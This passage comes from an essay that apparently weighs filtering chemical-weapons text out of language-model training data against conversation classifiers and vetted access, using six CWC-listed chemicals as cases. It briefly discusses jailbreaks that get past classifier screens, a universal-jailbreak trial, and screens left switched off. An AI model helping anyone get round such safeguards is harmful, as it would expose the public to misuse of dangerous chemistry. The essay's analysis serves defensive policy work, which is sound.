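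In a separate test, He and colleagues put 64 alarming biological terms into 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and translations. Every detector, including a full classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. They didn't run a chemical version, but "phosgene" in a crossword clue might well cause the same problem.

Even the improved probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms. These can contain many stretches that look suspicious, so requiring several before flagging a conversation gives less protection against false alarms. These detectors judge live conversations, whereas a filter for training text can see the whole document before deciding. But if the filter learned the same shortcut of treating technical terms as suspicious, it would delete the industrial text that content-based removal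 is meant to keep.

### Auditing, labels and dual-use text

Classifiers are harder to audit than lists. Chen and colleagues set their threshold at 0.939, which no one can interpret without the classifier. Two companies could adopt the same written rules, train different classifiers on them and delete different documents. Publishing the rules, as Anthropic did for its conversation filters, would help, and a trusted auditor could inspect samples of what a filter removed and kept. But the developer can't publish the weapons documents that would best show the classifier is right.

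The labels are a further weakness, because developers often use artificial examples instead of real weapons text. For their chemical detectors, He and colleagues generated all the training questions. A language model split Anthropic's published rules into separate points and invented experts and amateurs who might ask about them. For each combination of a rule, a person and a situation, it wrote one harmful and one harmless question. This avoids collecting dangerous material, but the detector learns from a language model's version of what a chemist would ask. Real training text also includes patents, scanned manuals and badly translated safety sheets. The failure of Anthropic's best-scoring classifier shows that the difference between artificial and real text can matter a good deal.

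The Anthropic study also used WMDP questions both to generate harmful documents for comparing the detectors and to test the finished models. A filter that removes text resembling WMDP answers will look effective on WMDP even if it misses other kinds of weapons text.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately added mistakes to their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by removing more text, but it also removes more of the knowledge the developer wants to keep. However, a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did almost as well as one trained on labels for every token. Chemists could therefore mark whole paragraphs of a manual as sensitive or harmless, which is much easier than marking each word.

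Text written for industry can also be useful for weapons, and better labels won't settle what to do with it. Parts of a plant manual on making and storing a toxic chemical safely could help someone with hostile plans, even if the manual never mentions a weapon. The plant is lawful under the general purpose criterion, so a filter that follows the criterion will keep the manual. Anyone who supports content-based removal has to accept that the model will keep some knowledge an attacker could use. A developer can make the filter stricter, but the model will then start to lose industrial chemistry.

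Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier could miss some influential passages because they don't look relevant. It detects knowledge about a subject, which is only a rough guide to the text that gives a model a dangerous ability. They describe filtering as a blunt instrument that is hard to get right for dual-use information. They still consider it the safer option for now, because people can too easily get around the safeguards that developers add to finished models.

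## The case for leaving the chemistry in and controlling access

Anthropic has tried both filtering and safeguards on finished models, and it reached the opposite conclusion to Rathi and Radford about chemical and biological weapons. It now relies mainly on its conversation classifiers.

Supporters of this approach think models should not be made ignorant of chemistry that so many people use at work. They would treat a model's knowledge of phosgene much as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats phosgene in a factory, allowing it to stay but checking what people do with it.

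### Why Anthropic chose screening over filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained the company's reasoning in a post on X. He began with the main attraction of filtering, which few other safeguards share. Jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less if the model knew little about dangerous subjects.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the results, but probably only if the filter removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

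Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Classifiers seemed to offer strong protection, and the company could adapt them to different threats and update them when someone found a new jailbreak. Wei thought filtering might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

Wei's post sounds less encouraging than the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which filtering removed a third of a model's advantage over guessing. The two are compatible, though, because that model knew little about weapons to begin with. Wei's post gave no figures, and part of its argument was a forecast of what further work would have required.

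### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien of the *Deep Ignorance* team, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed the post but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Anthropic had not published the experiments, so outsiders could not tell how much dangerous ability or legitimate knowledge the models had lost.

O'Brien also asked how carefully Anthropic had built the filter, since a simple blocklist and a multistage system can give very different results. O'Brien questioned whether the company had tested the models with textbook-style questions or with practical tasks designed by experts. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

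O'Brien's most practical question was what had replaced the deleted text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers replaced it with extra general biology, and O'Brien reported that this restored most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering. A developer who skipped that step might blame filtering for a loss that was fairly easy to avoid. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had tried to restore lost knowledge by training the models further on safe material.

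Replacement should work in chemistry too, but only if the filter leaves suitable text. A developer who removes only weapons documents can add more about pesticides, plastics and industrial safety, but one who removes every document that names phosgene has no harmless text about phosgene left to add. Extra text about polymers might restore the model's general chemistry, but it wouldn't teach the model how a plant should respond to a phosgene leak. O'Brien's point therefore supports filtering documents by content much more than removing every document that names a listed chemical.

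O'Brien accepted that crude filtering will struggle to remove one narrow subject without affecting related ones. But so little research is public that nobody knows how precise a good filter could be. EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change as models grow, but lacked the computing power. O'Brien hoped they could do this later in 2026 and would have been delighted if Anthropic had published such a study.

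That missing study matters to the disagreement because *Deep Ignorance* used fairly small models, while Wei was writing about models that people use for serious scientific work. A larger model may be better at filling gaps in its knowledge by inference. It may also be better at keeping ordinary chemistry after a filter has removed weapons text, and either effect could be stronger.

### A general model and a specialist model

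O'Brien suggested that a developer could avoid much of the trade-off by offering two models. The developer would first train a model on filtered text and prepare it for general use. This model might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, which O'Brien thought would be enough for more than 99 percent of users. The developer would then train a copy further on the text the filter had removed, and offer that copy only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists.

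Further training can restore knowledge that filtering left out, and the plan takes advantage of this weakness. A jailbreak of the general model would also reveal less, because the sensitive material was never in it. The developer would have to maintain two models and guard the second closely, but would not have to train the second from scratch.

O'Brien's reasoning assumes that a fairly small group of scientists needs the sensitive knowledge and that most of the risk comes from the general public. This may be true of advanced virology, but not of the six chemicals, which firefighters, mine medics, lorry drivers, strawberry growers and cosmetics company staff all need to know about. Registering all of them would be a huge job, many would never think to apply, and someone dealing with a leaking tanker can't wait for a company to approve an application.

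O'Brien's proposed cut-off would avoid most of this problem. The ordinary uses and hazards of these chemicals fall well below doctoral level, so the general model should include them. The specialist model would hold only more sensitive material, such as detailed research on weapons agents. Choosing the specialist model's contents from a control list would work much worse, because it would put information about shampoo ingredients behind the same registration form as information about nerve agents.

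### What ignorance of the six would add

The benefit of removing knowledge of these six chemicals from any model depends on what an attacker would lose. Most text about them gives an attacker no more help than a search engine would. Textbooks describe their industrial uses, safety sheets and regulations cover their hazards, and the treaty names them in a list of chemicals with some connection to weapons.

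Deleting text about triethanolamine would bring the least benefit, because removing material such as shampoo labels would not make a model safer. For the other five chemicals, a good filter for weapons content would already target the text that connects them with weapons, so deleting the rest of the writing on them would add little protection.

The main obstacles for an attacker have probably always been gaining practical skill and obtaining materials and equipment, rather than knowing which chemicals to worry about. The OPCW working group on AI points to both obstacles, and says chemists acquire the skill through years of solving problems in the laboratory. Removing six names from a model's knowledge would not make materials or equipment harder to obtain. It would also do little to prevent the model from helping with practical problems, because that help draws on its knowledge of chemistry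 as a whole.

The same is true of AI tools that design new molecules. The working group cites a study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then produced tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic. Deleting text about six chemicals known for more than a century would not have prevented that.

Removal could still help, because a model trained on industrial manuals can answer questions about them, which may save an attacker some time compared with reading the manuals. Nobody appears to have measured how much time this would save for these six chemicals, so the benefit may be small but is not necessarily zero.

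Access to search further reduces the benefit of deletion. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a search tool supplies information in much the same way, but automatically. The table gives a rough judgement of what deletion would add in different situations.

| How someone uses the model | Where facts about the six could come from | What deletion would add |
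|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, with search | Public pages that the model retrieves | Very little |
| On the developer's servers, without search | Training, or text that the user pastes in | A short delay |
| Downloaded, with search | Public pages that the model retrieves | Very little |
| Downloaded, without an internet connection | Training, or files that the user supplies | The time it takes to find a textbook |

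Search also reduces the harm that deletion does to legitimate users, which is a point in favour of removal. A model with no training on chloropicrin could still look up the product label for a grower and offer some help, though it would probably interpret the label less well than a model trained on thousands of similar documents.

Search creates a larger problem for filtering as a whole. If a model can find dangerous text online, its developer needs a way to stop it from using that text to help an attacker, such as training it to decline or having a classifier check the conversation. A safeguard that works well should also cover dangerous knowledge from training, so filtering the training data would add less. This argument is persuasive as long as the safeguard is reliable and always on.

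### What the OPCW's advisers recommend

In its March 2026 report, the OPCW working group favours controls on users and their requests. It discusses identity checks for chemistry software, which could, where appropriate, also cover where users work and what they want the tool for. The group took this idea mostly from research on biological tools and describes it only as possibly relevant to chemistry.

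Checking users does little good if an attacker can go to another supplier. The group therefore wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer such tools, paying special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification. Hotchkiss and Mousannif also give these platforms priority in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their slides on the report. The OPCW would contact the companies to make them aware of the treaty and encourage them to adopt safeguards. It has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it depends on their cooperation.

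The group also recommends drawing up a list of warning signs for national authorities. Its examples include chemical work without a legitimate context and risky requests that escalate over time. The group adds that misuse can be accidental, as when someone lacks the expertise to recognize a danger. A model could warn that person only if it had knowledge of the hazards.

Some checks can take place outside the model. Cloud laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that carry out experiments. The working group cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organizations offering such services. Because the customer never handles the materials, governments that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of what is happening. The group points to controls on who can log in, what jobs they submit and what records the laboratory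 keeps. Those controls work equally well whether the customer got the idea from a model or a library.

Besides a chatbot for inspectors, the group wants the OPCW to explore using AI to identify chemical threats that are not yet on the schedules, and to predict properties that would help inspectors detect dangerous chemicals and protect themselves. That work needs tools with a thorough knowledge of toxic chemicals. A developer that removed this knowledge from its public model could train a separate one for inspectors, but it would have to put back everything it had removed.

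### Screening and vetted access in practice

Anthropic's 2026 models show both the advantages and the drawbacks of controlling access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent most chemistry and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life science researchers use the newer model without those safeguards.

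This resembles O'Brien's proposal, except that both groups of users get a model with the same knowledge and only the screening differs. Anthropic can therefore change who has access without retraining. But anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

In the same month, *Making Claude a chemist* (Kamber, 2026) described Anthropic's work with professional chemists to make its models better at chemistry. The first project tested how well Claude reads NMR spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. Anthropic was doing this work while diverting most chemistry questions away from its best public model. Doing both is consistent with Wei's position, in which the company keeps the knowledge in the model and decides separately who can use it.

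The screen was deliberately too broad at first. It affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all subjects, but it would have diverted most questions from chemists. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier for biology, but requests about toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus models for the time being.

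Toxicology matters for all six chemicals, because much of what workers need to know about them concerns exposure and poisoning. The August update made it easier to get answers to everyday health questions and gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. A farm worker who asked about sore eyes after fumigation would probably benefit, but a specialist setting an exposure limit for chloropicrin might still be diverted to the weaker model.

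Even so, a mistake by this kind of screen does less harm than a mistake by a training filter. The user still gets an answer from a capable model, along with a notice of the switch. A gap in training data affects every user, and the model may give a poor answer without any sign that something is missing.

Vetted access is meant to help people whose work the screen interrupts. The programmes announced so far concentrate on the life sciences:

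| Programme | Who it is for | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan | Eligible academic laboratories | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and US government partners | GPT-Rosalind for biodefence and public health |

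Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs life science researchers to the first of these and security teams to a separate programme. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the academic plan in October 2026, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced the other in May. An engineer at a polyurethane plant or a metallurgist at a gold mine does not obviously qualify for any of them. Anthropic's usage policy gives its two programmes as examples and reserves the right to set conditions for each, so the company could add one for industrial chemistry.

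Such a programme could build on some existing paperwork. Large producers of Schedule 3 chemicals already provide information for their government's declarations, and buyers in countries outside the treaty need certificates. A developer could accept similar evidence from a phosgene producer. A grower or a small ink company would have nothing comparable, which is another reason to keep basic information about these chemicals open to everyone and reserve vetting for more sensitive work.

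Controlling access also means monitoring what customers do. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparable later models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The company promises not to train new models on this data and logs any staff access to it. A chemical manufacturer might still hesitate to enter details of a confidential process.

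A professional background does not guarantee good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Developers would therefore need to keep monitoring users after approving them. The case also shows that a company that controls access can cut off a suspicious user without denying everyone else help with biology.

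### When the screen is missing

The argument for access control depends on the screening being switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. As a result, Anthropic downgraded its earlier assessment of the risk. A filter on training data can't be left off for one group of users, because whatever it removed is missing from every copy of the model.

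Screens can also fail when they are on. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of requests), and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch. Its outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours before Fable 5's launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. These are good reasons to have a second layer of protection, and removing weapons text from the training data could provide it.

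Models with open weights may have no first layer of safeguards. O'Brien argued that the debate about trade-offs is reasonable for models like Claude only because they have other safeguards. O'Brien sees a need to keep dangerous knowledge out of open models until someone finds safeguards that survive further training by people who download the models.

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights therefore can't use Anthropic's solution and has a much stronger reason to filter out weapons content, but not the ordinary chemistry of the six chemicals.

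## How much harmless text a list of names would remove

The four positions disagree first about how much harmless text a list would remove. Nobody appears to have searched a training collection for the names on a treaty list and published the count, but some arithmetic and a few public counts of papers and patents give a fair idea of what it would be.

### Precision from three numbers

A filter's precision depends on how common the targets are, how many of them it catches, and how much harmless text it flags. Call the share of documents that are targets *p*, the recall *r*, and the share of harmless documents that the filter flags *f*. The filter then correctly removes p × r of the whole collection and wrongly removes (1 − p) × f, so:

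precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of 1,000,000 concern weapons. A filter catches 980 of them and also flags 2 percent of the other 999,000, or 19,980 documents. It removes 20,960 documents in all, of which 980 concern weapons, so its precision is about 4.7 percent. Only the 2 percent figure varies in the table.

| Harmless documents flagged | False positives | Precision |
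|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49.5% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 91% |

Recall and the rarity of weapons documents also affect precision, but a developer can do less about them. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.7 to 4.8 percent. If weapons documents were ten times rarer, precision would fall to about 0.5 percent, and developers can't control how rare they are. To reach 50 percent precision, the filter must flag only about one in 1,000 harmless documents, which is about how often weapons documents occur in this example.

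Real filters for rare things produce similar figures. *DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for music notation in scanned library pages. A first filter went through 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. Its precision was only 1.5 percent, even though it wrongly flagged just 2.5 percent of the pages without music. The project could tolerate this because a second, more careful stage checks the flagged pages, a step that strict list-based removal lacks.

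A filter with a loose threshold can also remove harmless text. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested ways to delete training examples that overlap with test questions. At one loose setting, 52 of the 59 removals sampled were mistakes.

### The same list on different text

A list's false-positive rate depends on the text being filtered. Figures in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, imply that its biology blocklist flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents in a test set made up largely of scientific papers. On web text, the blocklist flagged only about 8 percent of all documents. Of the documents it flagged in the test set, 44 percent were targets, and the share was that high only because targets made up more than a third of the set.

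A list of chemicals would work in much the same way. The 2 percent figure is probably too high for the web as a whole, since most pages never mention phosgene, but probably far too low for patents, safety sheets and trade magazines.

Weapons documents may also be much rarer than one in 1,000. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that they make up one document in 100,000 and that a list flags one harmless document in 1,000. Precision would then be about 1 percent. DCLM, the web collection behind most of the training text in *Deep Ignorance*, has 2.9 billion documents in the version that infini-gram's *API Endpoint* describes. The list would wrongly remove about 2.9 million of them, or 0.1 percent. A supporter of removal could reasonably call that loss small, but it would fall mostly on writing about chemicals.

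Developers often choose to accept low precision. Glarou and Jaggi set their medical filter to remove 99 percent of medical documents, at a precision of 45 percent. The threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would have left 15 percent of medical documents in the training text. They point out that a model's knowledge of a subject improves quickly when even a few documents get through.

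This choice is tolerable, though, because medicine is a common subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 percent of the text, so if the test figures hold for the whole collection, their filter removed roughly 12 percent of the harmless text. If a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate targeted a subject found in one document in 1,000, less than 1 percent of the documents it removed would be about that subject.

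### Counts of papers and patents

If a filter matches a single name, its precision is the share of documents with that name that are real targets. A sample of documents that mention phosgene is therefore enough to estimate the precision of a filter for that name.

One way to start is by counting patents. PubChemLite's *Hydrogen cyanide*, a page in a University of Luxembourg database, lists 109,948 patents and 14,201 scientific references for the chemical. The table compares these counts with those for the other five chemicals and for mustard gas (from PubChemLite's *Mustard gas*). The last column shows the largest possible share of each chemical's patents also linked to mustard gas, on the extreme assumption that every mustard gas patent also names the chemical.

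| Chemical | References | Patents | Highest possible overlap with mustard gas patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triethanolamine | 903 | 179,603 | 11% |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 14,201 | 109,948 | 18% |
| Phosphorus trichloride | 23 | 98,917 | 20% |
| Thiodiglycol | 119 | 63,899 | 31% |
| Phosgene | 982 | 36,741 | 54% |
| Chloropicrin | 253 | 31,316 | 64% |
| Mustard gas | 2,004 | 19,918 | |

Of the six chemicals, triethanolamine has the most patents in PubChemLite, about nine times as many as mustard gas. At least 89 percent of triethanolamine's patents therefore have no link to mustard gas, and the true figure must be far higher, because many mustard gas patents will have nothing to do with triethanolamine. For hydrogen cyanide, the figure is at least 82 percent.

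These ceilings leave out other weapons. They are of little use for phosphorus trichloride, which governments listed because of nerve agents, and they omit patents on hydrogen cyanide as a weapon itself. They also include any patent linked to mustard gas, and some of those may be for protective clothing or medical treatment.

PubChemLite lists more patents for thiodiglycol than for phosgene, even though industry makes far less thiodiglycol. Production tonnage is therefore not a reliable guide to how much text a filter would remove. Many patents probably name thiodiglycol or triethanolamine only in a long list of solvents or bases that an inventor might use.

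The ceilings for phosgene and chloropicrin are too high to be much use. PubChemLite lists relatively few patents for phosgene, and PubChemLite's *Chloropicrin* lists relatively few for chloropicrin, so in principle more than half of them could mention mustard gas. Samples of scientific writing are more informative here.

*Sample records for phosgene*, a page of search results from the US government portal Science.gov, begins with 20 abstracts and reports. Three mention war, terrorism or nerve agents, and a fourth mentions sulfur mustard in connection with an earlier drug trial. None is about making or using a weapon. The others include work on gas detectors, treatments for lung injury, the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, air quality in aircraft cabins and a case of poisoning from paint remover.

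In this sample, 20 percent of the records mention weapons in some way, but none are real targets. A random sample of 20 with no targets would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14 percent. This sample isn't random, and it contains duplicates, including three records of the same patented invention. It can show that most scientific writing on phosgene is harmless, but not how close to zero the precision would be.

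A drug database from NCATS, a US government research centre, gives a similar impression. Of six papers listed there under phosgene, one concerns weapons, and its intended readers are anaesthetists and intensive care staff. Six papers listed under chloropicrin deal with fumigants, drinking water and soil minerals.

### What the counts can't show

No comparable sample exists for hydrogen cyanide or triethanolamine, so the patent ceilings are the best evidence for those two. Patents and papers also differ from the web pages that make up most training text. Popular writing about phosgene probably discusses the First World War more than patents and papers do, and histories of the Holocaust name hydrogen cyanide. Well over 20 percent of web pages about either chemical could therefore mention weapons, though most of those pages would be history rather than instructions.

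The totals also vary between versions of the same page. Another version of PubChemLite's triethanolamine page lists 165,139 patents, about 14,000 fewer. Patent and paper counts can also give opposite impressions of the same chemical. PubChemLite's *Phosphorus trichloride* lists only 23 references but almost 99,000 patents, so anyone who looked only at papers would mistake a major industrial chemical for an obscure one.

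Subject headings can also mislead. The US National Library of Medicine defines its heading for phosgene as a highly toxic gas "that has been used as a chemical warfare agent". A program that read this definition with each paper's record would find a reference to warfare for every paper under the heading, including those about aircraft cabins.

Short names cause a different kind of error, because many have other meanings. A text-mining table from the University of Freiburg lists CG, phosgene's military code, as a human protein. The synonyms for hydrogen cyanide in NIST's *Hydrogen cyanide* include "AC", which also appears in air conditioner manuals. The Contact Dermatitis Institute tells people with a triethanolamine allergy to look for "TEA" on labels, and a filter that ignored capitalization would delete a lot of text about tea. A sensible developer would leave these abbreviations off the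 list, but the filter would then miss documents that use no other name for the chemical.

Better counts would be fairly easy to get. The infini-gram service lets anyone search several training collections, including DCLM, for a word or phrase. A researcher could count the documents that name each of the six, read a few hundred at random, and report how many concern weapons. This would replace most of the guesswork here and cost very little compared with training a model.

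### A few names can do most of the damage

AI developers have borrowed lists from other fields before. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A word listed there by mistake removes only one suggestion, but a training filter using the same list removes every page that contains the word.

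*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a similar experience with a list of about 4.6 million web addresses intended for universities. When the researchers tried it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of what it removed because they included blogging platforms and popular news sites with thousands of pages each.

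The researchers repaired the list by checking every address that matched more than 4,000 pages. A developer who started from the CWC schedules could do the same with chemical names, and triethanolamine would presumably be among the first dropped. This would greatly reduce the number of false positives. It would also create exemptions based on how often ordinary text uses a name rather than on schedule or tonnage.

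### Would any of the six names pass the 40 percent rule?

O'Brien and colleagues excluded such names with their 40 percent rule, which was based on the share of a term's occurrences that came from target papers.

That percentage depends heavily on the collection used to measure it. About one in five of the expert-labelled training papers was a target (15,231 out of 74,272), so a word equally common in target and non-target papers would have scored about 20 percent. To reach 40 percent, a word had to be roughly two and a half times as common in the target papers as in the rest.

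The same rule would be much harder to satisfy on ordinary text. If one document in 1,000 were a target, a word would have to be more than 650 times as common in the targets as elsewhere. The names of nerve agents might meet that threshold, but probably none of the six chemicals' names would.

Triethanolamine fails most clearly, because even the extreme assumption about mustard gas gives it only 11 percent of patents. Hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride have so many industrial patents that they seem unable to reach 40 percent. The small samples for phosgene and chloropicrin contain no real targets.

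Thiodiglycol comes closest to passing. Its ceiling in patents is 31 percent, but doctors and toxicologists write about it largely in connection with mustard exposure, so it might well pass in a collection of medical papers if every paper on mustard gas counted as a target. It would fail if the developer counted only text about making or using weapons. Mustard gas itself might fail under that definition, because so much of the text about it concerns its victims.

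A developer could also change the result by choosing different comparison text. In a collection where a fifth of the papers concerned chemical weapons and the rest came from general chemistry journals, thiodiglycol would probably pass and phosgene might. Adding patents, ingredient lists and safety sheets to the harmless side would make both less likely to pass. The comparison should include those documents because the training text to be filtered will contain them.

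### Documents with two or more listed names

A chemical filter that used the two-term rule from *Deep Ignorance* would keep most shampoo labels. It would also keep the chloropicrin entry in the pesticide database of AERU, a research unit at the University of Hertfordshire, if the entry named no other listed chemical.

But the rule has to count chemicals rather than names. The safety data sheet *Triethanolamine 99* gives both "triethanolamine" and "trolamine" as names for the product. If the list contained both, the sheet would meet the two-term rule with a single chemical. Supplier pages have the same problem, because suppliers try to include every name a buyer might search for. Sigma-Aldrich's *2,2′-Thiodiethanol* lists several names for that chemical, including "thiodiglycol".

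Safety writing often names a second chemical for good reasons. Bionity's reference page *Chloropicrin* describes the chemical as less toxic than phosgene, and that comparison alone would be enough to delete the page. A clinical guide to phosgene, such as the one in StatPearls (2024), could be deleted if it compares the gas with another lung irritant on the list.

Compliance text is even more likely to be removed. The Haz-Map entry on thiodiglycol is mostly about mild irritation of the skin and eyes, but it also lists the chemical as controlled under the CWC because of its connection with sulfur mustard. Molbase's supplier page *111-48-8 structure, C4H10O2S* discusses the chemical's use in preparing microscope samples, then adds a similar note. A two-name rule would remove supplier pages that warn customers about the treaty and keep those that don't.

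Customs and transport rules would be affected most, because they list chemicals by the hundred. The 2006 compliance handbook, which groups eight scheduled chemicals under one customs code, would exceed the limit in a single line. A table of dangerous goods for lorry drivers would exceed it many times over, as would any guide that reprinted the schedules to explain them.

The amount of text removed also depends on how a publisher divides it. CAMEO Chemicals, a US government database for emergency responders, has a separate page for triethanolamine, and a page like that may name only one listed chemical. If a publisher combined the same pages into one handbook, the filter would delete the whole handbook, including the pages on chemicals that no government has listed.

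A higher limit, say five names, would keep more safety sheets, but it would still remove the regulations and would miss a weapons document about a single chemical. The number of listed names seems to measure mainly how long and official a document is.

### Removing whole documents or only passages

Classifiers have a similar problem with long documents. O'Brien and colleagues split documents that were too long for their classifier into chunks, and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless document with one chunk has a 1 percent chance of deletion. With 10 chunks the chance is almost 10 percent, and with 100 it is 63 percent. The filter would therefore delete harmless textbooks and plant manuals much more often than short web pages.

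Removing only the flagged passage avoids this, and each mistake then removes much less text. The average document in the DCLM collection has about 1,470 tokens. If a list wrongly flagged 2.9 million documents of that length, deleting them whole would remove about 4.3 billion tokens. Cutting a 50-token passage from each would remove about 150 million, or a thirtieth as much.

The filter would still make as many mistakes as before, and about 99 percent of the passages it cut in that example would be harmless. Whether this matters depends on where the name appears. A shop's page about shampoo would lose only its ingredient list. A manual for a phosgene plant names phosgene in nearly every paragraph, so a filter that cut a passage around each mention would leave little more than the table of contents. Filtering individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, would help with such a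 manual only if the classifier looked for weapons content.

A list could still be useful for choosing which documents to examine more closely. *Deep Ignorance* used its blocklist this way, and its classifier, set to a high threshold, removed only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist had flagged. If the proportion were the same for a chemical list, a developer who let a classifier make the final decision could keep roughly eight of every nine documents that the list alone would have deleted.

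## What a model would lose in industrial chemistry

It helps to define competence in industrial chemistry by the tasks people bring to a model, because a count of deleted documents doesn't show how much worse the model would become at those tasks. A competent model can help a plastics engineer choose a polymer or an additive and help a mine treat its cyanide waste. It can explain an exposure limit to a worker, help a plant plan for a leak, and advise a drug company on which residues to check for in an intermediate (a compound made on the way to the finished medicine). It can also help a company fill in its CWC declaration.

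Some of the knowledge behind these tasks follows from general chemistry. A model that had never read about phosphorus trichloride could probably work out from similar compounds that it reacts with water. But regulators chose the exposure limits, and diplomats chose the 30-tonne threshold for declaring Schedule 3 production. A model that lacked those numbers couldn't work them out by reasoning, so it would have to look them up or guess.

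### Direct and indirect loss

A model's direct losses are facts about the chemical itself, and its indirect losses are other facts that happened to be in the same documents. The table gives examples of both.

| Chemical | Tasks that would suffer | Direct loss | Indirect loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Planning for a leak; advising a site nurse after an exposure; checking a drug intermediate for residues | Symptoms can take hours to appear | How plants inspect hoses and valves |
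| Hydrogen cyanide | Treating cyanide waste at a mine; setting a gas alarm; treating someone who has breathed smoke | Exposure limits and signs of poisoning | How mines store and monitor their waste |
| Chloropicrin | Explaining a label to a grower; answering a neighbour with sore eyes | How long to stay out of a treated field | Which soil diseases attack strawberries, and what else controls them |
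| Phosphorus trichloride | Responding to a tanker spill; choosing a stabilizer for a plastic; filing a CWC declaration | Water makes a spill worse | How different plastics additives compare |
| Thiodiglycol | Choosing a solvent for a dye; checking whether an export needs a licence | Its low toxicity and its place in Schedule 2 | How textile printers get dyes into cloth |
| Triethanolamine | Adjusting the acidity of a skin cream; advising someone with an allergy | Its other names on labels | What the other ingredients in the cream do |

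Indirect loss depends on how many other documents cover the same topics. Thousands of pages about strawberry diseases never mention chloropicrin, so a model would still learn to recognize the diseases. It would lose more of what advisers write about treating soil, because that advice often mentions chloropicrin. For triethanolamine, most of the loss would probably be indirect, because a typical document mentions it only briefly. For phosgene, more of the loss would be direct.

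Filtering training data by a list of chemicals can also remove safety warnings while keeping descriptions of the process they apply to. Gold mines use sodium cyanide, which is not on the CWC schedules, but the hazard to their workers is hydrogen cyanide gas, which is on Schedule 3. A filter for Schedule 3 names would therefore keep many documents on extracting gold with sodium cyanide while removing the ones that warn about the gas. The resulting model might help a metallurgist with extraction but fail to mention the risk of poisoning.

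The declaration task has a similar problem, because a company that makes phosphorus trichloride has to know the chemical is on a schedule before it can declare it. List-based removal would delete most of the text that explains this, and a manufacturer using the model could then get the false answer that it has nothing to declare. Content-based removal should leave all of that text in place.

### Accidents that nobody names in advance

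Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide can both form by accident. The heat of welding can break down vapour from some chlorinated solvents, which workshops use to clean metal, into phosgene. Burning plastics and fabrics release hydrogen cyanide. It can also escape from a mine's cyanide solution, so mines keep the solution alkaline and install gas alarms.

People in these situations often won't mention the dangerous gas, because they don't know about it. A welder might ask a model how soon after degreasing a part it is safe to start work. A useful answer would warn about phosgene, but the model can give that warning only if it connects solvents and welding with phosgene, or at least with a toxic gas.

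Search helps less here than with a direct question. A model asked for the exposure limit for phosgene can look it up. But when a welder asks about cleaning a part, the model has to recognize that there might be a hazard before it will search for one. A cautious model might look up safety guidance for every welding question and find the warning that way. One that didn't search would probably give reasonable advice about drying times and leave out the warning.

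The filter would also have deleted much of the general advice that might have prompted suspicion. Welding safety guides typically cover eye damage, metal fumes, fire and poor ventilation as well as toxic gases, and a single mention of phosgene would remove the whole guide. The model would still learn to recommend goggles, because many guides don't mention phosgene.

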